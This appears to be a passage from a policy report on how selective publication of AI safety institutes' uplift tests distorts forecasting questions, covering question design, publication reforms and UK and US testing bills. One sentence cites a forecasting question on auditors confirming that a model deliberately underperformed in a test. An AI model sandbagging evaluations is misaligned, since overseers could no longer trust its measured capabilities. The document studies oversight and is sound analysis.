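If the institute publishes 10% of its positive results, the chance of a YES is 0.172 × 0.10, or 1.7%. If it publishes 90%, the chance is 0.172 × 0.90, or about 15%. Even if it published every positive result, the chance would be only 17%, because some models go untested and the tests miss some uplift.

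A forecaster who answers 2% when positive findings are rarely published is therefore right about the question. But anyone who takes that 2% as the chance that the model is dangerous underestimates that chance by a factor of 15.

Forecasters who disagree sharply about uplift can also give similar answers to the question. Suppose one thinks there is a 5% chance of real uplift and another thinks there is a 90% chance. If both expect the institute to publish 10% of its positive results, they should enter 0.6% and 4.4%, which both look like a confident no.

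Scoring makes this worse by rewarding knowledge of publication policy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. If the model does provide uplift but no report is published, the question resolves NO. The forecaster who entered 2% then scores 0.0004, while one who entered 30% as an honest estimate of the danger scores 0.09.

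### What real questions have done

Few public questions rely on either institute. The closest match is Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It resolves YES if, by the end of 2029, one of several bodies "explicitly states that AI has materially lowered barriers" for non-experts to create such threats. The list includes the "US AI Safety Institute", a name no longer in use, and the "UK Frontier AI Safety Institute", which was never the UK body's exact name. The market had six traders and stood at 70%.

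The question can also resolve YES in other ways, such as through a peer-reviewed study, a documented attack or a new regulation that cites the risk. It therefore depends less on the institutes, but a government could pass such a regulation without anyone having measured uplift. The rules also leave unclear whether some existing evidence counts. The UK institute found that AI helped novices write feasible virus protocols, which might count as lower barriers, but a trader might object that a written protocol is not a threat.

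A question in *Research questions*, a set from 2026, lists both institutes among the auditors that could confirm that a model had deliberately underperformed in a test. It resolves NO if none of its sources reports a case by the end of 2027. The question also allows "credible private confirmation", so a finding that officials don't publish could still count, but other forecasters can't check the evidence that decided their scores.

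Developers' system cards have also caused problems. In late 2024, a forecasting survey with 421 respondents included a question on whether OpenAI would report a model with a "High" CBRN score, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. A model could reach that score by giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat, so the question was close to one about uplift. A version on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), stood at 40% with nine forecasters at one point. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* shows the same question at 10%.

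Then OpenAI rewrote the framework that defined the scores. The survey's organizers announced in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* that the question "will resolve AMBIGUOUS" because the new framework tracked these risks differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest, later recorded a YES anyway because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old threshold. A matching question on persuasion stayed unresolved because OpenAI had dropped the category. The cyber version avoided this problem because an OpenAI product had reached the required level before the change, and Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* resolved YES.

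The survey is also evidence against assuming too much secrecy. The median respondent gave the CBRN question a 30% chance. Epoch AI thinks respondents overestimated OpenAI's incentive to underreport, though it gives more weight to their underestimating how much models could help with biology. Developers' reports on their own models differ from government findings, but a forecaster who always assumes that results will go unreported will sometimes be wrong.

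A question writer can also miss a report that has already been published. AI Digest told respondents that the best score on the hacking benchmark Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US center had already published a score of 45% for o1.

Two Manifold questions resolved differently after the US center was renamed in June 2025. *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump* resolved YES. *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety*, on whether anyone would announce the institute's shutdown in 2025, resolved NO because a moderator considered the renamed center a restructured version of the same organization. The wordings differ enough that both answers are defensible, but traders disputed both. One trader had asked about a renaming in the comments on the shutdown question. Its description covered only what would happen if Trump lost the election, and the author's later comment on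 which budget cuts would count as a shutdown didn't settle whether a renaming would.

Some question writers have tried to specify what happens if no report appears. Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* asked whether a new study would find that chatbots made it far easier to plan how to obtain a pandemic agent. The question would be void if no study similar to two earlier ones appeared, and would resolve NO if such a study found little change. The author also named two people to consult in unclear cases. A trader still argued that the system card for o1 might already settle the question, because "similar" was undefined.

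A published finding may also be too vague to resolve a question. A trader in Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* predicted that if a developer's tests gave a positive result, the public would hear only something vague. The question's creator replied that a statement about "extensive capacity to aid with bioweapon production" would be too vague for a YES. But experiments on a private model count under the question's text, so a true YES could easily go unrecognized.

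A forecasting question can leave out the reporting body altogether. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* asks whether a model exists that can make non-experts meaningfully better at dangerous tasks, and its four traders gave 75% for the start of 2027. Metaculus' *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025) instead asks when the company will "first report" that level. The Manifold wording is closer to what people want to know, but whoever resolves the question has to judge the danger from the same incomplete public record as everyone else.

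### Rewriting a bad question

A typical first draft might be "Will the UK or US AI Safety Institute report that AI gives substantial uplift by December 31, 2028?" This question doesn't define "substantial" or specify which kind of attack and which models count, and both institutes' names are out of date. If neither institute reports anything by the deadline, the question resolves NO.

A better version would be "If a qualifying study appears by December 31, 2028, will it find that a model raised novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points compared with using the internet alone?" It could use the following rules.

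- **Model class.** Closed general-purpose models first released to the public in 2027.
- **Evidence.** A randomized trial of a biological laboratory task, with at least 100 novices using the model and 100 using the internet without AI. The report must give both success rates.
- **Sources, in order.** (1) A report by the UK institute or the US center. (2) A system card that gives both success rates from an institute's trial. (3) A trial by a university or independent evaluator. If several qualify, the highest on this list decides, and the earliest within that level.
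- **No report.** If no qualifying study appears by the deadline, the question is void and the platform returns all stakes.
- **Changes to the institutes.** Each name includes any body that takes over most of the institute's testing for biological misuse. If an institute closes without a successor or stops publishing, the remaining sources decide.
- **Unclear cases.** Two named biosecurity experts decide. If they disagree, the question is void.

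Each rule excludes some useful evidence. Restricting the question to models released in 2027 prevents an old result from settling it, but also excludes studies of slightly older models that are still in wide use. Requiring a trial rules out benchmarks, which are much more common. Neither institute is known to have published a laboratory trial on a named closed model, so at present nearly every question this strict would be void. A question writer who accepts written plans as well as laboratory work will get more answers, but the additional answers will be about planning rather than laboratory performance. NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies may eventually provide a definition of acceptable evidence that question writers can use.

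The threshold of 10 points replaces the vague "substantial", but chance can push a result across it. If 20% of the internet group would succeed on average and the model's true uplift is 4 points, a trial with 100 people in each group will show an uplift of 10 points or more about 15% of the time. Requiring larger groups would reduce that error but make qualifying studies even rarer.

The question can still be resolved from the fallback sources if officials stop publishing. But these sources bring back the developer's influence, since a company is more likely to publish both success rates when they look good. Applying the rule on successors also still requires judgment, because testing work can be divided between several offices.

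Voiding the question when no report is published is the worst choice. The next table applies the silence model to a looser question that accepts any published test result, resolving YES if the result is positive and NO if it is null.

| Share of results published | YES if silence counts as NO | Void if silence voids the question | YES among questions that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of positives, 40% of nulls | 1.7% | 73% | 6% |
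| 30% of positives, 30% of nulls | 5% | 76% | 22% |
| 90% of positives, 40% of nulls | 15% | 59% | 38% |

With the publication pattern in the top row, a tournament of 100 such questions would score forecasters on about 27 of them. Forecasters may not spend an evening researching a question that will probably be voided.

Voiding a question keeps a missing report from counting as a NO, but it doesn't correct for selective publication. The last column shows that when alarming results are held back, only 6% of the questions that aren't voided resolve YES, although 30% of the models provide uplift. When publication is even-handed, 22% resolve YES, which is how often a test gives a positive result.

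A question writer can avoid part of this problem by tying the question to a particular trial before anyone knows the result. In August 2025, Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about a randomized trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the trial's results. This approach is possible only if the testers are willing to disclose that a trial is under way.

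For government tests, the practical substitute is to add a companion question, "Will a qualifying study appear by December 31, 2028?", which should resolve NO if none does. Forecasters then give one probability that a study will be published and another for its finding if it is, so a low probability of publication can't be mistaken for reassurance about the model. The second question doubles the forecasters' work, and questions on this subject have so far attracted only a handful of forecasters each.

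## Which reforms would make silence more informative?

If an institute listed the models it had tested and published every null result by a fixed date, readers could learn a lot from a missing report. Compulsory testing alone would barely help them interpret one. The debate in London and Washington is still mostly about compulsory testing, which has other merits.

### What each reform can change

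A reform can change how many models an institute tests, how often its tests detect real uplift, and how often it publishes the results. The illustrative figures from the silence calculation (a 30% prior, with 80% of models tested and 60% of uplift detected) show how much each matters. In the first row, officials publish 10% of positive results and 40% of null results.

| Reform | Models with no report | Chance of uplift for a model with no report |
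|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 34% |
| The institute tests every model | 66% | 35% |
| It tests every model and detects 90% of uplift | 69% | 38% |
| It publishes 90% of all results | 28% | 30% |
| It publishes every null result, but still only 10% of positives | 35% | 53% |
| The same, with a public log of tested models | 35% | 84% if the log lists the model, 30% if not |

Testing every model moves the estimate by one point, because readers still can't tell a withheld warning from an unremarkable result that nobody wrote up. Publishing 90% of all test results leaves the estimate at the prior, but this is still a good outcome because readers then have a result for 72% of models.

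The reform in the last row achieves the most with the least disclosure, because officials publish no additional alarming results. But the rule has to be strict, because if one null result in ten goes unpublished, the 84% falls to 64%. An institute could also meet the rule by running tests too weak to find anything, so each published null result should include the smallest uplift that the test could have detected.

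### Britain's promised law

The British government said in 2024 that it would put its institute on a statutory footing, meaning an act of Parliament would establish it and define its job. Such an act would make the institute harder to close, but would not by itself oblige a developer to hand over a model. Hersey (2024) reported in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* that Patrick Vallance told lawmakers that testing might remain voluntary.

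In a House of Commons exchange on May 20, 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson was still asking, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" The minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the government's plan for AI's economic opportunities and did not mention a bill. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member, asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach and was told only that conversations on further policy were continuing.

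A month earlier, Narayan had answered a written question about requiring independent assessments of dangerous systems by saying that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. Narayan also said the institute had tested "over 30" models, the same figure as six months before, although it had kept testing new ones. Readers can't work out what is missing from a rounded total.

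By July 8 the minister was telling Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) adds that Narayan defended the voluntary system by saying that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute their recent core models before deployment. Less than two months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute.

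A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill that September. In December, Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

A British power to compel testing might not have covered Mythos 5.1. Such a law would most naturally apply to models that companies release in Britain, and Anthropic offered this one only to approved American organizations. The White House also reportedly asked that American testers go first, so a British order would have left Anthropic facing conflicting demands from the two governments.

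The wording of a law would also affect what testers can detect. As eWeek points out, a testing requirement would have to specify whether it covers only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. Testers who receive only the base model could miss much of its cyber uplift.

Parliament could help readers more by placing a duty on the institute than on developers. The act that gives the institute its legal basis could require it to report every year which models it tested and how many results it withheld. Developers would not have to share more than they do now.

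### Three bills in Congress

Three American proposals, none of which is law, would make outside checks compulsory. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test | Main control over release |
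|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and power to block a release |

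The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public rules on publication, at least in the version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that version as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two documents that the public would see:

- Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, covering the model's capabilities and the developer's risk assessments.
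- Large developers would also publish a redacted version of a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.

A transparency report on every new model would ensure that some information about each one is published. But the developer would write the report and could remove material to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Almost any finding on uplift could be removed on at least one of those grounds. The audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, and a company could follow them fully even if its model greatly helped attackers.

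The more thorough check would apply only to developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verification organization and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The summary doesn't include a duty to publish the verifier's assessment.

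The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) improves on present practice in one respect, by requiring justifications for redactions and letting the new regulator set standards for them. Readers would gain most if those standards required developers to mark each redaction and state the reason publicly.

The July text's definition of catastrophic risk also covers help with weapons "that is not publicly available". It excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model behind chatbots, so last year's chatbot doesn't count as a public source. That is the right baseline for a government and would prevent a developer from reducing the 12 points in the invented trial to 4 by comparing its model with an older one.

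However, the exclusion applies to information, while much uplift comes from help in using it. A model could guide a novice through a published laboratory protocol and catch every mistake without revealing anything secret. A developer could argue that such help falls outside the definition, even if a trial showed it doubled the success rate.

Licensing under the MONITOR Act would make a model's release informative even if nobody published a report. If the regulator had every model tested and blocked 90% of those with a positive result, then with the same illustrative figures, only 17% of released models would provide uplift, close to the 15% for models with a published null result. But if the regulator also approved models that give dangerous help, on the grounds that their safeguards seemed strong, readers could infer much less from an approval.

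In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) wants monitors inside AI companies who "can evaluate the risks, report them and ensure transparency". If these monitors reported only to the regulator, the public would be no better informed than it is now.

The SAFE AI Act would change testing itself the most. Government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, even internally, according to Hashim and colleagues. Permanent staff inside a company wouldn't have to fit their work into a two-week access window, so they might have time for a human uplift study. Most of the measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

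*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises "increased transparency from frontier labs". That is a duty on companies, but the government itself stopped the US center's reports in June 2026. Requiring the government's own evaluators to publish would address that problem directly. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so there may be room to add such a duty.

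An older bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would take a middle course by setting up a federal testing program to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for oversight. Members who saw all the results could tell whether officials were publishing only the convenient ones, even if they couldn't disclose the details.

### Publication rules without a new law

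The institutes could improve their publication practice without the power to compel tests, but they would need their governments' consent and perhaps changes to their agreements with developers.

The first reform would be a public log that records, for each test, the facts readers need to tell one kind of silence from another, as in this invented entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Named once the developer has released it |
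| Access | March 2 to March 18, with a daily query limit |
| Versions | Public version, and one without trained refusals |
| Subjects | Cyber and chemistry (biology not tested) |
| Methods | Benchmarks and safeguard tests, no human trial |
| Draft read by | The developer, for factual errors and trade secrets, and one security agency |
| Result | Cyber published, chemistry withheld for security reasons |

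Readers of this entry would know that the lack of a chemistry result may be informative and the lack of a biology result is not. Outsiders could also count the missing reports, as Turner's team did for antidepressants using the FDA's files.

Yearly totals of positive results would make the log much more useful. Suppose an institute logs 40 tests in a year, publishes ten reports, one of them positive, and then discloses that nine of the 40 results were positive. Readers can work out that it published one of nine positives (11%) and nine of 31 nulls (29%), so they don't have to guess how selective it is. They also know that eight of the 30 unpublished results (27%) were positive.

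Fixed deadlines would help readers judge when an institute's silence is informative. An institute could commit to publishing a result within 90 days of a model's public release or recording in the log that it is withholding the result. Readers could then ignore silence until the 90 days had passed. Counting from release would avoid revealing unannounced models. Models that a company uses only internally would need a separate deadline, perhaps a year after testing ends, and the institute could omit the model's name if necessary.

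Marking redactions matters most when a cut leaves a misleading number behind. For example, a report on the invented trial could give the 2 points for the public version but omit the 12 points for the version without refusals. A line stating "results for one other version removed at the developer's request" would warn readers that the 2 points are not the whole finding. METR's Anthropic report includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss, which shows that testers can mark redactions even after heavy cuts.

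A statement of who reviewed the draft should also specify what power each reviewer had and whether the conclusions changed. These details would take only a few sentences and would let readers distinguish a check for factual errors from a right of approval.

Other proposals concern who does the testing. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive new models early.

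Outside assessors could well improve detection. But the plan protects findings from developers much better than from officials, because the centers depend on government funding and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. Published criteria for partners would make access fairer but would not reveal what the tests had found.

Rules for private evaluators are becoming more urgent. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit its methods for approval. It could lose its license if those methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, it would keep its license if it had reported the weakness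 and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to act. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses in writing, at least to the government.

### Objections and replies

Some people expect developers to share less if sharing becomes mandatory, because a law can require them to provide a model by a certain date but can't easily require the extra help that some companies now give voluntarily.

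Supporters of compulsion reply that companies' goodwill can end suddenly. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A law could also set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more.

This disagreement is mostly about facts, and evidence could settle much of it. If a country made testing compulsory, researchers could compare how long testers had access, and which versions they received, before and after the change. Until then, nobody knows how much of the extra help would continue. The objection is weaker against a log, which doesn't require developers to give access, though a developer might still refuse to share a model if the log would show how little it had shared.

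Staffing is a more immediate problem. Transformer puts the US center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. One pending bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Neither amount looks sufficient to place evaluators inside every leading developer.

Testers also lack methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposed framework for federal rules and finds that the framework's most important requirements rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". A law that requires tests before good ones exist will produce many null results that rule out very little. If the law also lets a developer release a model whenever the testers run late, a shortage of staff will allow models to be released before testing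 is finished.

A log needs few extra people, because testers already know every fact in it. Full reports take much longer to write. An institute with little money could reasonably start with the log and a one-page summary of each null result. Either institute could find out how many hours this would take by trying the system for six months.

The hardest objection is that a log can reveal secrets. Listing a model only after its release protects the developer's plans but can still expose the finding. In the illustrative figures, if an institute publishes every null result, a model marked "withheld" has an 84% chance of uplift, which attackers could also infer from the log.

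Officials could hide the alarming results by also withholding some harmless ones, but the public would then learn much less from silence. If officials published only half of the null results, the estimated chance that a logged model without a report had an alarming result would fall from 84% to 38%. No rule can let the public learn from silence about a particular model while keeping attackers from learning the same thing. Publishing yearly totals avoids this conflict if the institute runs enough tests that nobody can guess which models had positive results, but it gives readers only an average.

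How much the word "withheld" helps an attacker is a factual question, and it probably helps less when the model is on sale than when only a few partners can use it. More testing won't settle whether the public is entitled to a warning that also helps some attackers, because that depends on values.
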